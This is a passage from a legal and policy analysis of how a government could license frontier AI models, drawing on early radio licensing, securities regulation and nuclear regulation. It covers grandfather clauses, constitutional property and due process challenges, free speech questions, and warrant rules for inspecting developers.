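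Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares legal change to flooding. If people expect the government to pay for flood damage, they will build too much on flood plains. Likewise, if manufacturers expect to be exempted when their products prove harmful, they will invest too much in products that might be harmful. If the government has only just discovered a hazard that existed all along, Kaplow thinks it may even be right to make firms pay for harm they did before the law changed. Otherwise they have no reason to worry about harm that the government has not noticed yet.

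Shavell replies that this reasoning suits taxes and strict liability, where firms pay for whatever harm they do, better than it suits regulation by fixed standards. A regulator can exempt only those firms whose compliance would cost more than it was worth. And if a firm was already regulated, the old standard determined what equipment it bought, so the hope of a future exemption could not have made it less careful.

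That answer works well for a factory that installed the smoke scrubber the old rules required, but less well for an industry with no earlier standard, where firms have chosen their own precautions. Firms that expect the legislature to exempt whatever already exists have less reason to build safely. Kaplow's argument is therefore strongest when a government regulates an activity for the first time.

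The case against grandfather clauses depends on the new law being a good one, because an exemption from a bad law limits the damage. But a legislature that could reliably identify a bad law in advance could decline to pass it instead of exempting existing businesses.

### Choosing a date that has already passed

In *Allocation and Uncertainty*, Nash (2009) calls the use of a past date to prevent such a rush "retrospective allocation" and gives two American examples. Under rules issued in 1993, the owner or lessee of a fishing vessel qualified for a share of the halibut and sablefish quota only if the vessel had landed either fish legally between 1988 and 1990. When Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, it based each plant's free allowances largely on the fuel it had burned from 1985 to 1987.

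The method is not perfectly fair, since a crew that fished for twenty years and stopped in 1987 got nothing. It also becomes less effective with use, because firms that have seen several governments reward past activity may start building a record before anyone has proposed a law. Nash suggests that governments should vary the criteria unpredictably, but this would make it harder for honest firms to plan.

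Even an imperfect past cutoff date is usually better than a future one. The 250 stations that rushed onto the air in 1926 would have gained much less from doing so if Congress had reserved its grace period for stations already broadcasting that June.

### Fairness and politics

The fairness argument is that people who obeyed the law when they invested should not lose their money because the law changed. Kaplow regards this as circular because everyone knows that laws change, so an owner is entitled to expect protection only if the government has a policy of giving it. But this overlooks how much owners differ in their ability to protect themselves. A family that lives off fishing cannot spread its risk as a large company can, and may have had no practical way to prepare for a quota.

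But the fairness argument justifies only limited relief. A company that built a power station in 1965 and expected to use it for forty years had, by 2005, received everything it could fairly have counted on. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits.

Grandfather clauses may be easier to defend on political grounds. Existing firms, unlike future ones, have employees, shareholders and lobbyists. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* describes how stricter rules for new sources of pollution suit nearly everyone with influence. Incumbents get protection from competitors, environmentalists get a tough standard that at least looks like progress, and legislators can put most of the burden on "unbuilt factories".

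If a law can pass only with an exemption, the alternative is no law. In the worked example, each new plant that complies is worth 15 to society, so a law that covers only new plants is still much better than nothing. But Kaplow points out that an exemption can win over opponents of a bad law as easily as opponents of a good one. It also goes to the losers with the most influence, even though others may have more to lose.

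The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) argues that the Act's exemption for old plants did grave and lasting harm to public health. Oren, in *Struggling for Context*, questions its account of why Congress included the exemption and doubts that an attempt to regulate the old plants in 1970 would have worked. The boiler study cannot settle that disagreement because it measures the exemption's effects, not what Congress or the EPA could have achieved without it. Even if Oren is right about 1970, that would not explain why the exemption needed to last into the next century.

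### Which activities suit an exemption

| | Favours exemption | Favours applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type of precaution | Part of a structure that is expensive to alter | Routine work, such as inspection or record-keeping |
| Existing protection | Does most of what the new rule requires | Little or none |
| Harm | Small and stable | Severe or growing |
| Lifespan | Short, or hard to extend | Long, or renewable part by part |
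| New entrants | Cannot arrive before the cut-off date | Can arrive quickly |
| Effect on competition | Slight | Incumbents can undercut newcomers |

A firm may have a good case for relief from some requirements but not others. A chemical plant might deserve time to replace a storage tank but have no excuse for failing to inspect it or report leaks. A legislature can therefore exempt particular equipment and still require the firm that owns it to get a licence.

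A government can also choose a form of relief that does less harm. Kaplow generally prefers paying incumbents to exempting them, because payment lets the harmful activity stop at once. He thinks a general delay is usually worse than an exemption, since newcomers escape the rule too. A delay for incumbents only, such as the later deadline the European Union gave older AI models, avoids this objection because it is in effect a temporary exemption.

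Regulators could also make the rule itself easier for incumbents to meet. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011), in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief*, criticise the usual practice of first choosing the ideal standard for newcomers and then deciding how far to spare incumbents. A very strict standard with a generous exemption may leave few newcomers to meet it. Revesz and Westfahl Kong suggest a milder standard with less relief may work better.

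Suppose a simpler safety measure in the worked example would prevent harm worth 20, and would cost 5 at a new plant and 18 at an old one. The net gain at a new plant would still be 15, as under the stricter rule, but an old plant would show a net gain of 2 instead of a loss of 15. The legislature could then apply the rule to everyone, so no company would have a reason to rush.

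## Property and due process claims by existing firms

A legislature can refuse to give existing firms extra time or exemptions. A firm that gets less than it wants can argue in court that the law entitles it to more. In the United States, it has five main arguments, each of which leads to a different remedy if it succeeds.

| Claim | What the firm argues | What it usually gets if it wins |
|---|---|---|
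| Taking | The government has taken its property | Compensation, while the law stays in force |
| Due process | It lost something it was entitled to without a fair procedure | A proper hearing |
| Retroactivity | The law penalises what it did before the law passed | Freedom from the law for its earlier conduct |
| Lack of authority | Congress never gave the regulator this power | An end to the rule or order |
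| Speech | The licence is a permit to publish | An end to the scheme, or stronger safeguards |

### The station that would not stop

Radio station owners made the property argument soon after 1927. American Bond & Mortgage, a securities seller, and Trianon, a Chicago ballroom operator, shared a station that had been on the air since 1924. In 1927 they moved it to Homewood, about 25 miles from the city, and merged it with another station. They built a new transmitter there under a permit from the Federal Radio Commission and got a sixty-day licence, which the Commission renewed several times.

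The owners ran one of the 164 stations that had to justify themselves under General Order 32. At the hearing in July 1928 the owners produced letters from listeners in the United States and Canada who liked the programmes. The Commission refused to renew the licence, which ran out on 1 September. The owners threatened to broadcast anyway, and the government asked for an injunction.

Judge Wilkerson had ruled for Zenith three years earlier, but in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (N.D. Ill. 1929) he ruled for the government. The Commission had given the station's frequency to two Texas stations that shared the broadcasting hours. Another station on that frequency would have cut the area they could serve from about 500,000 square miles to at most 18,000.

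The owners argued that the Radio Act let the Commission destroy an established business without paying for it. Wilkerson replied that all property is subject to reasonable regulation, and that a business has no claim to compensation for having to obey it. Nobody could have a right to a particular frequency that overrode the proper use of this power. By this reasoning, the waiver that every applicant had to sign added nothing to the government's power, and it did not imply that a station would have had such a right if it had not signed. If Wilkerson was correct, Congress gained less from the waiver than its critics supposed, though a signed waiver may still have discouraged lawsuits.

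The owners also argued that the Commission's refusal was void. Wilkerson thought this would not help them even if true, because the Act banned broadcasting without a licence and they would still not have one. Their remedy was to appeal to the court in Washington that Congress had chosen for such cases, and they had not done so.

The station's owners challenged the injunction, arguing that the Commission should have made the surviving stations compensate them. They pointed out that they had spent over $100,000, that nobody had complained about how they ran the station, and that the Commission had closed it only because there were too many stations. In *American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States* (1931), the Seventh Circuit saw "much of merit" in this argument but rejected it. The court reasoned that a broadcaster has only the permission in its licence, unlike an owner of coal land, who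 has a vested right. It added that the owners had given up any older claim by accepting a licence under the new Act. Making surviving firms compensate closed ones is still a reasonable option for a legislature that wants to close surplus operators without ruining them or charging taxpayers.

### The stations that appealed

General Electric did better, though not on its property claim. Its station WGY in Schenectady, New York, had broadcast since 1922, and on 790 kilocycles since 1923. In its November 1928 reshuffle, the Commission gave that frequency to KGO in Oakland, California, which General Electric also owned. WGY could still use it, but had to stop each evening when the sun set in Oakland. It therefore went off the air on average at 7:56 p.m. in December and 10:32 p.m. in June, during the hours when most people listened.

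In *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the D.C. Circuit treated the Commission's cut to WGY's broadcasting hours as a refusal to renew General Electric's licence. The court accepted that a reasonable limit would have been lawful whatever the company had invested, but found this one unreasonable. General Electric had put about $1.5 million into the station, and its engineers had developed important equipment there. Many of the more than two million people living within 100 miles depended on WGY. The investment thus helped the company mainly as evidence of what listeners would lose. The court ordered the Commission to renew the licence at the same frequency and power, with no limit on hours.

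The Commission asked the Supreme Court to reverse the appeals court's order for WGY. In *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric Co.* (1930), the justices held that they could not review the order, so it stood. Congress had let the appeals court replace the Commission's decision with its own, which in the justices' view made that court a second regulator. Six weeks after the ruling, Congress limited the appeals court to questions of law and made the Commission's findings of fact final if substantial evidence supported them. Stations rarely won after that. The Federal Judicial Center cites an expert who in 1938 called the chance of a successful appeal "infinitesimal".

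In *Carrell v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Commission's decision to abolish portable radio stations as a class. The case concerned three stations that had held licences since 1925, and nobody accused their owner of misconduct. The court upheld the ban because roving transmitters would interfere with fixed stations and would be hard to supervise. The Commission had also treated the owner fairly. It had warned in April 1927 that it would license portable stations only for very limited periods, and it heard the owner's case before it refused. A regulator can therefore refuse licences to a whole class of incumbents without finding fault with any of them, if the evidence supports the rule.

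The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the power to close stations in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Brothers* (1933). A station in Gary, Indiana, wanted a frequency that two Chicago stations shared. The larger Chicago station, WIBO, had been on the air since 1925, had cost about $346,000 and employed 55 people. The Commission closed both Chicago stations and gave the frequency to the Gary station, against the advice of its own examiner. Illinois had 55% more than its quota of radio service and Indiana 22% less, and Chicago listeners could get similar programmes elsewhere. The appeals court called the decision arbitrary.

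The Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that broadcasters had made their investments and contracts subject to Congress's power to regulate. The Commission did not have to prove misconduct, because it was sharing out a limited supply rather than punishing anyone. It had expressly made the renewal of the Chicago licences depend on the result of Gary's application, and Hughes approved of temporary licences for that purpose. But he said the Commission had to consider the "equities of existing stations", which were "not to be the victims of official favoritism".

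### How much depended on scarcity

AI developers would answer that one company's model does not interfere with another's. Chips and electricity are scarce, but companies buy them, and the government does not have to allocate them.

The judges relied on scarcity to explain why a good station might have to close and why nobody could own a frequency. Neither point applies easily to AI. A developer owns its chips and has a much better claim to own a model's parameters than a station had to own a wavelength, so in the Seventh Circuit's terms it is more like the owner of coal land.

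Wilkerson also relied on older and broader reasoning from cases about slaughterhouses, tea importers and doctors. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), a new law required doctors to have a diploma, pass an examination or show ten years' earlier practice in the state. Dent had practised since 1876 but met none of these conditions, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. There was no limit on how many doctors could practise in West Virginia. Read with *Dent*, the radio cases are good authority for making incumbents pass a safety test, but they give little support for closing a safe developer because there are too many developers.

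Scarcity mattered most in free speech claims. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment claim by the radio networks in 1943 because radio was a limited resource that was not available to everyone. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to the internet.

### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If officials physically seize something, they almost always have to pay. If they only restrict its use, courts apply a looser test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upset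 the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, since the owner could still run the station as before and earn a reasonable return.

A developer refused a licence for its main product could show severe economic harm. The other two factors would usually favour the government, because a safety rule is unlike a seizure and developers can hardly claim that they never expected one. Some have called for oversight themselves. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes Anthropic as a long-standing advocate of government oversight of truly dangerous models.

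Landowners have extra protection because, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that removes all of a plot's economic value is usually a taking. But the Court warned that owners of other commercial property should know that new regulation might make it worthless. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers from birds killed legally before the ban, partly because traders could still keep and display them. An AI developer that must stop offering a model but may keep its parameters is in much the same position. An order to hand the parameters to the government would be far more likely to require payment.

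*Title 47* of the U.S. Code still contains the radio waiver, but copying it into an AI law might achieve little. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop that it required them to set aside. The Court rejected the argument that growers had accepted this requirement as a condition of being allowed to sell raisins. It reasoned that selling one's own goods is not a special benefit that the government can trade for a constitutional right. A judge could apply the same reasoning to selling access to an AI model.

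### Hearings and renewals

Courts rarely strike down a safety law as irrational, so due process claims are usually about procedure. A legislature can pass a general law without hearing each firm, but a regulator generally has to hear a firm before ending its licence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the firm would lose, the risk of error and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the burden on the government.

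Property and due process claims depend on the firm having something it is entitled to keep. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that due process poses little risk to a licensing scheme. But they advise regulators to make clear what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, also protects licence holders. Before starting proceedings to withdraw a licence, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides.

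That last rule would have weakened the short licence, the radio commissioners' best tool, because a station that had applied in time could have stayed on the air until the commissioners made a final decision.

The Act also defines a licence to include a registration or a statutory exemption. A developer with a temporary licence could therefore claim this protection, and perhaps so could one relying on a grandfather clause. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the renewal rule to a shipping company's temporary permit, which remained in force past its 180-day limit while the company's application for a permanent one was pending. A firm that has never held any permission is entitled only to a decision within a reasonable time.

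### Retroactive laws

The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time. The main protection against retroactive civil laws is the courts' presumption that a statute does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Barbara Landgraf left her job after a co-worker sexually harassed her, and while her appeal was pending, Congress allowed damages in such cases. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply the new remedy to the earlier conduct.

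A court first asks whether Congress clearly stated that the law covers past events. If Congress did not, the court asks whether applying the law would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, the court presumes that Congress did not intend the law to cover past events. A law is not retroactive merely because it upsets plans that people made under the old rules.

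A requirement to hold a licence from next January is not retroactive, even for a model already on sale, but a fine for having released that model last year would be. The law could require a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but penalising the developer for copies downloaded before the law passed would raise a serious retroactivity problem.

Congress can generally impose civil liability for past conduct if it does so clearly and has a rational purpose. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court barred Congress from making a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier. Four justices called this a taking, and a fifth called it a denial of due process.

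### Authority from Congress

Zenith won in 1926 because Congress had not given the Secretary of Commerce the power he was using. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened that argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal, because an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI models would require new legislation.

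The Commerce Department tested the limits of existing law on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone to comply. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that a later lawsuit alleged Anthropic had about ninety minutes to obey.

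Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis for the order. The department often uses that Act to tell chip makers privately that they need a licence to supply a particular customer, but it had never written so broad an order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the use of export law as unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, names the legal difficulty in its title. It is unclear whether the company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and reads the reply. If it does not, the department lacked power over the models, just as the Secretary lacked power over Zenith's wavelength.

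The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a legal technology firm and Anthropic customer, called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a federal court to cancel the order. The Trump administration lifted the export restrictions a week later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

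The government may have had a good reason to act. It was worried about a reported way around the models' safeguards, though Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models. But Transformer called the result the worst kind of licensing regime because it came after release, with no formal test or agreed threshold. The need for speed in a real emergency is an argument for Congress to create a limited emergency power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

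### Whether a licence would restrain speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. Whether this protects AI models depends partly on whether the licence covers a model's code, its parameters or the text it produces.

The closest cases also concern export licences. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed that its source code was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be expressive, but that judges may also consider what it does.

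Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not parameters. They reason that nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument, and that the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. Their opponents can reply that the purpose of those instructions is to produce language, so their function can't be separated from expression.

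Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that the outputs are protected too. Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and in 1965 the Supreme Court relied on that right to protect foreign propaganda sent by post. Barthold also relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated a social media company's choices about what to display as editorial judgement. A developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse to do.

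Mark and Scher accept part of this. They think the outputs are protected as the speech of the person using the model, but they deny that an output is speech just because someone hears it, since the sound of a falling tree isn't speech even when a person hears it. They expect courts to permit licensing even if models are protected, as long as the procedure is fair.

The risk to protected expression would depend largely on the licensing test. A regulator that checks whether a model can break into computer systems is concerned with what the model does, while one that checks whether its answers are accurate or balanced is judging what people may read. Instructions for making a weapon are a harder case, because the danger comes from the content. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear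 limits and so threatens protected expression. The risk is greatest if the test is vague enough for officials to use it against a company whose politics they dislike.

Litigation so far has concerned disclosure rather than licensing. xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to LawAI, a judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but cautioned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, and the company appealed. A licensing requirement would restrict developers much more than a duty to publish a summary, so a challenge is nearly certain.

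### Writing a law that can survive

The drafter should put the ban in the statute itself, define the models it covers, and state expressly that it applies to models already in use. This answers the objection about authority and makes Congress's intention clear. It also prevents a developer that is refused a license from continuing to operate while it argues that the refusal was invalid, as the Homewood station tried to do. The penalties should apply only to conduct after a stated date.

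Existing firms should have time to comply, which reduces their losses and weakens a claim that the law defeated their expectations. The length of this period can vary with the danger. If temporary licences are meant to end on a fixed date, the statute must say that section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act will not extend them, because a later law can override that Act only expressly.

Before refusing an existing firm a license, the regulator should give written reasons, disclose the evidence and hold a hearing. If an AI model poses an immediate danger, the regulator could suspend it first and hear the developer within days. The regulator cannot give fair notice of a standard it keeps secret. This is a weakness of the Trump administration's AI framework, which was still unpublished when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

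*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether model parameters are speech. The strictest model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to prove its case there. In 2002 the Court held that these requirements do not apply to permit schemes that ignore content, such as those for events in a park.

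If judges applied *Freedman* to AI, they would probably reject show-cause hearings like those the radio commissioners held in 1928, because those hearings put the burden of proof on the incumbent. A cautious drafter could require developers to submit test results and safety plans, but make the regulator prove that a model already in use is too dangerous to remain available.

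## How a new licence gives inspectors access

A regulator that has to prove a deployed model is too dangerous needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Congress faced the same problem with radio stations, brokers and reactor owners, and put an inspection clause in each of the three Acts that covered them.

All three clauses date from before 1967, when the Supreme Court began to require warrants for most inspections of business premises. None mentions a warrant, so a legislature that copied any of them today would leave the courts to decide how the warrant requirement applies.

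### What officials could inspect

In the Radio Act, the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to inspect "all transmitting apparatus" and report violations to the radio commission. One agency therefore inspected the stations and another decided whether they kept their licences. The commission could also gather evidence without a visit by ordering stations to keep records of their programmes and transmissions, summoning witnesses, and demanding books and papers. It could require a sworn statement from a licence holder at any time, and revoke the licence if the answers revealed a reason that would have justified refusing it in the first place.

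Section 17 of the Securities Exchange Act required exchanges, their members, and many other brokers and dealers to keep whatever records the SEC prescribed, and it allowed SEC examiners to inspect them "at any time". This power did not depend on registration. From October 1934, examiners could inspect the records of dealers who made a market over the counter, though these dealers did not have to register until January 1936.

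The nuclear clause was tied much more closely to the licence. Section 161 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 703* (1954), the Atomic Energy Act, let the AEC require records and reports and inspect "activities under licenses". It did not mention premises. Someone who used nuclear material without a licence broke the law but fell outside the clause, so the AEC would have needed a subpoena or a court's help to investigate. The Act also let the AEC enter a plant to recover nuclear material or to run it, for example during a war or national emergency declared by Congress, but these powers were not meant for routine inspection.

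| | Radio Act | Securities Exchange Act | Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object of inspection | Transmitters | Accounts, correspondence and other records | Licensed activities |
| Inspector | Secretary of Commerce | SEC, and the Federal Reserve Board on credit | AEC |
| Does access depend on a licence or registration? | No | No | Mostly |
| Other ways to get evidence | Sworn statements, witnesses, papers | Subpoenas that courts enforce | Subpoenas |

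The third row matters most during a grace period, when a right to inspect only licensed activities does not cover incumbents that are still unlicensed. Congress avoided that gap in 1934 by attaching the duty to the business of dealing in securities.

### The first inspections

The Commerce Department's radio supervisors could measure a station's frequency from a distance and compare it with the frequency the station had been assigned. They needed to go inside only to check things that a receiver could not pick up, such as the condition of the transmitter.

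The SEC also did much of its monitoring from a distance. Its staff continuously followed price quotations from the two big New York exchanges, and every exchange had to submit complete lists of its daily transactions. In its first year the SEC investigated trading in 67 securities for signs of manipulation. Its study of the reports that directors, officers and large shareholders filed on their own dealings led to ten field investigations.

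Its main programme of visits to brokers concerned loans to customers. In about a year, a special unit examined 197 firms to see whether they obeyed the Federal Reserve Board's limits on buying shares with borrowed money. The results helped the Board find violations and judge whether its new rule was practical. But an examiner who checks what customers owe a broker may learn little about what the broker owes everyone else, and Richard Whitney's insolvent firm went on trading until 1938.

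Nuclear inspection started more slowly. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954, but the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) did not approve a policy for inspecting licence holders until the first half of 1956. During those months, its staff inspected several research reactors, including those at Pennsylvania State University and the University of Michigan. In the second half of 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) carried out nine inspections of five reactors that were preparing to start or had just started.

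The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also had about 4,000 licences for radioactive materials to check. The licensed materials ranged from harmless exhibition samples to powerful sources for medicine and industry. The AEC was still organising groups in its field offices to inspect these users. In June 1957 the AEC (1957) counted 4,109 users of radioisotopes, about 12% more than six months earlier.

The reactor inspectors had few general standards to apply because the AEC thought the technology was too young for general rules on reactor design and operation. Instead, they checked each reactor against its own licence and collected information for future rules. This is a sensible way to begin in a new field, but it gives inspectors a lot of discretion, which later became a legal problem.

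The inspectors had the advantage of starting early, when the AEC issued a construction permit. Before the AEC decided on the operating licence, they watched equipment tests and trial runs and saw how well the operators knew their procedures. When a business is already operating, inspectors have to reconstruct these early stages from records.

An inspector who found an immediate danger could suggest that the operator deal with it, but only the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself could issue an order. A memorandum from the AEC (1958) shows the routine for lesser faults: the inspection division asked the licensing division to write to the firm, and planned to review the corrections at the next inspection.

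### Why a new industry is harder to inspect

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, turned him away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled for the owner, even though Congress had authorised such inspections without requiring a warrant.

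The Court made an exception for closely regulated industries, reasoning that people who go into a business with a long tradition of government supervision, such as selling liquor or guns, know what to expect. This reasoning applies poorly to incumbents under a new licensing law, because they went into the business before it was supervised.

A long history of regulation helps but may not be essential. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about inspecting mines, the Court said that a test based only on the age of the regulation would be absurd, because it would rule out warrantless inspections in new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. That example is less helpful to AI regulators than it looks, because the government controlled nuclear technology from the start, while American AI developers built their companies without comparable controls. Mazuzan and Walker describe how the Atomic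 Energy Act of 1946 required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the Atomic Energy Commission or its contractors.

In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court applied the exception to a Brooklyn yard that took cars apart. Such yards were fairly new, but the Court treated them as a branch of the old and heavily regulated junk trade. It also set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

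- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work;
- the law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

The early reactor inspections might have failed the last condition, because the 1954 clause did not say when inspectors could come or what they could look at.

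The Court became stricter in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they had to comply. The Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mines and car junkyards. It did not add hotels, because nearly every business faces rules like their licensing and sanitary requirements.

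Under *Patel*, therefore, a licence alone does not make an industry closely regulated. The case for treating frontier AI as closely regulated would be stronger than it was for hotels, since the Court also relied on the fact that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Congress could support that case with findings about the danger and detailed safety rules. Even so, a drafter should assume that the exception will not apply, because the first developer to turn an inspector away may well win in court.

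### Warrants, subpoenas and licence conditions

An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. Under *Barlow's*, an inspector can get one without suspecting a violation, by showing a judge that the firm was selected under a neutral plan, such as one that selects every developer above a certain size once a year. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection can still be a surprise. In an industry with perhaps a dozen major firms, getting these warrants would be a small burden on the regulator.

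A subpoena orders a person to testify or a firm to hand over documents. The firm can object before it complies, so subpoenas meet the main requirement in *Patel*. Under the Exchange Act, the SEC could summon witnesses and records from anywhere in the country. If someone refused, the SEC could ask a court to order them to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is within its authority and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific.

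Subpoenas are slower than visits and give the firm warning. They can also prevent the government from prosecuting a witness. Under the 1934 and 1954 Acts, witnesses who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination still had to answer, but they gained immunity. Companies have no such privilege, so the immunity affects testimony from engineers and executives more than it affects company files.

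The third method is to make access a condition of the licence. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), which extended the warrant requirement to business premises, the Court said it was not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a firm opens or sells a product. An inspection that is part of an application for a full licence is therefore fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge, even if the applicant is already operating.

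The government's right to inspect a firm is less certain after the licence is granted. The government can argue that the firm agreed to inspections when it took the licence, as the US Supreme Court said of a gun dealer in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). A firm that was already operating would reply that it agreed only because it would otherwise have had to close.

The government can reduce this risk by making refusal a ground for suspending the licence instead of a crime, and by giving the firm a prompt hearing before any suspension. An inspector who is refused entry would then leave and report it. The firm would get its chance to object, as *Patel* requires, but could not keep refusing without putting its business at risk. In the rare case that cannot wait for a hearing, the regulator could get a warrant, and in an emergency it would not need one.

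A licence condition binds only the firm that holds the licence. Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies, which may have useful records, such as how much computing power a customer used and when. A developer cannot consent to a search of the cloud company's records. Congress dealt with a similar problem in section 17, which covered non-member brokers who traded through a member of an exchange. An AI law could likewise require cloud companies to keep records of large training runs without making them get the developer's licence.

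### Whether inspections are a taking

Even a search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment might be a taking of property. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, however short the visits, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter private land.

But the Court said most safety inspections are different. If the government could lawfully refuse a permit, it can instead grant one on condition that the owner allows access. The condition must serve the same purpose as a refusal would and be roughly proportionate. The Court expected reasonable health and safety inspections tied to a licence to pass this test easily, and gave the modern version of the 1954 nuclear inspection clause as one example.

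An inspector who visits a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities should therefore be safe from this claim. The clause would be harder to defend if it let inspectors look for other things. The nuclear clause, for example, extends to antitrust law, which has little to do with health or safety. Permanent passes to every building would also be harder to justify than visits to the teams and machines that the licence covers.

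### Records made before the law

The parameters and training records of an existing model are probably trade secrets and may be worth more than the building that houses them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided when the government must pay for using or revealing secrets that a firm gave it. Monsanto had spent over $20 million on safety data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the EPA publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

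The Court sorted the data by the law in force when Monsanto handed it over:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as a trade secret | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with stated exceptions | No, within the stated limits |

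Monsanto's rights depended on the law in force when it submitted its data, not on when it produced them. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026, Congress passes a licensing law in 2027, and an inspector asks for the training records in 2028. Under *Monsanto*, the 2027 law would govern what the regulator could do with those records. If the developer had already given some test results to a government laboratory in 2026 under a statutory promise of secrecy, that promise would still protect those results. The new law should honour such promises, or the government may have to pay compensation for breaking them.

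The developer's best reply is that an incumbent with millions of customers has less of a choice than Monsanto did. The Court treated Monsanto's submissions as voluntary because the company could have kept its data and not sold the pesticide in the United States. The Court also narrowed *Monsanto* in the 2015 raisin case, where it explained that the earlier decision concerned dangerous pesticides, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. A regulator would have to show that a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide than like raisins. That should be possible for a model that can help someone break into a power grid, but harder for an old model that falls under the law only because of the computing power used to train it.

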